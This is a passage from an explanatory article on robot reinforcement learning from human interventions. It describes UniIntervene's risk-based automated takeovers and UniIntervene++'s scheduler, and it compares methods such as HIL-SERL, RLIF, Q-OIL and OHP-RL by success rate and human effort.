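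| Pushing a ball | 70% | 36% | 46% |
| Moving a sand bag | 68% | 16% | 66% |

Mo and colleagues also tested crude corrections that moved the robot to a safe place without helping it towards its goal. On the sand bag task, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while SiLRI's fell from 66 to 30. This supports treating a correction as a preference when the person is mainly trying to prevent harm. With preferences alone, and no reinforcement learning from the task reward, the success rate at pressing the bell was only 34 per cent. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) also learns preferences from takeovers.

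### Automating the takeover

If people usually step in when progress stalls, a program that can measure progress could do part of their job. *UniIntervene* trains a network to estimate how close the robot is to success, with a value V from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk score from the last eight steps:

R = (1 − V) Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected per step. If V has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, the score is 0.020. If V has been falling by 0.01 per step and is now 0.3, the score is 0.060. If V pauses at 0.9, close to success, the score is only 0.003. The system therefore tolerates brief drops, which are normal when a robot adjusts its grip.

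When the predicted risk is high enough, the system searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries for the most similar situation. It steers towards the better position that the robot reached then. A person can still take over if this fails.

On five real tasks, adding the system to HIL-SERL raised average success from 81 to 88 per cent and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. Each task had 20 test attempts, so the gain is only seven more successes in 100 attempts, and the reduction in human control is the stronger result. The system learned from recordings made before training began, and the human-control figure doesn't include any work that went into those recordings.

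*UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that keeps learning as the robot improves. At each decision, the scheduler chooses whether to let the robot's policy act, steer the robot back towards a successful demonstration, or run a task program built from simple movements. Each use of either kind of help slightly reduces the scheduler's reward. The system also reserves regular periods without help, because the scheduler might otherwise keep choosing a reliable program and get no data showing that the robot had improved.

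On another set of five tasks, this system reached 89.7 per cent average success with only 0.77 per cent of steps under human control. HIL-SERL reached 83.7 per cent with 54.0 per cent human control. But the first system's robot received help on 56 per cent of steps, nearly all from the automated controllers. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tested it without the task program. Part of the operator's work has therefore become programming, which the intervention rate doesn't include. Someone also has to be available for emergencies, mostly early in training.

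In the ring transfer task, the scheduler raised the policy's share of control from 36 to 91 per cent as the robot learned, while the policy's success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

### Comparing the methods

The results below come from different robots and tasks, so differences between rows don't show which method is better.

| Method | What a takeover means | Human effort | Success without help |
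|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Useful data for reaching the goal | Takeovers fell to zero within 1 to 2.5 hours on most tasks | 100% on every task |
| RLIF | The step before it was a mistake | Person supervised 20 minutes of peg training | 100% for the peg, 95% for the cloth |
| Proxy value method on a real vehicle | The person's action is good and the agent's is bad | Takeovers declined over 80,000 steps | Completed its route |
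| Q-OIL | A promising area to explore | 11% and 18% of steps in the two-armed tasks | 70% and 50% |
| OHP-RL | The person's action is better than the rejected one | Takeovers declined during training | 68% to 100% |
| UniIntervene | Progress has stalled and the robot needs a better position | 14.6% of steps | 88% on average |
| UniIntervene++ | A safety override, with routine help automated | 0.77% of steps | 89.7% on average |

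HIL-SERL appears in most of the studies, and its results vary widely. It inserted a memory module in all 100 attempts in its original tests, but in 85 per cent of attempts in the *UniIntervene* study. In the whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled 30.5 per cent of its steps in that study and 63.1 per cent in the *UniIntervene++* study, although the same laboratory ran both on the same model of robot arm. The amount of human control therefore depends on the operator and the set-up as well as the algorithm. Operators who know which method is running may also unintentionally help some methods more than others. A fair comparison would have several people supervise each method without knowing which one was running.

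### The missing on-policy systems

None of the robot systems in the table uses an on-policy learner. Experience on a real robot is slow to collect, and off-policy methods can reuse it. In Q-OIL's real-robot experiments, the program made ten updates per step, each using 256 stored transitions, so over a run of 10,000 steps it used each transition about 2,500 times on average. PPO, an on-policy method, would need new data far more often. The robot in the *UniIntervene++* study took about ten steps per second, so a million steps would take about 27 hours of the robot's and supervisor's time.

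An on-policy agent would also have to leave the person's steps out of its policy update, even though those steps are among the most useful data in the systems above. The closest example is Conrad and colleagues' drone, but it trained in simulation, where steps are easy to collect, so it doesn't show whether a policy gradient agent could learn from a person quickly enough on a real machine.
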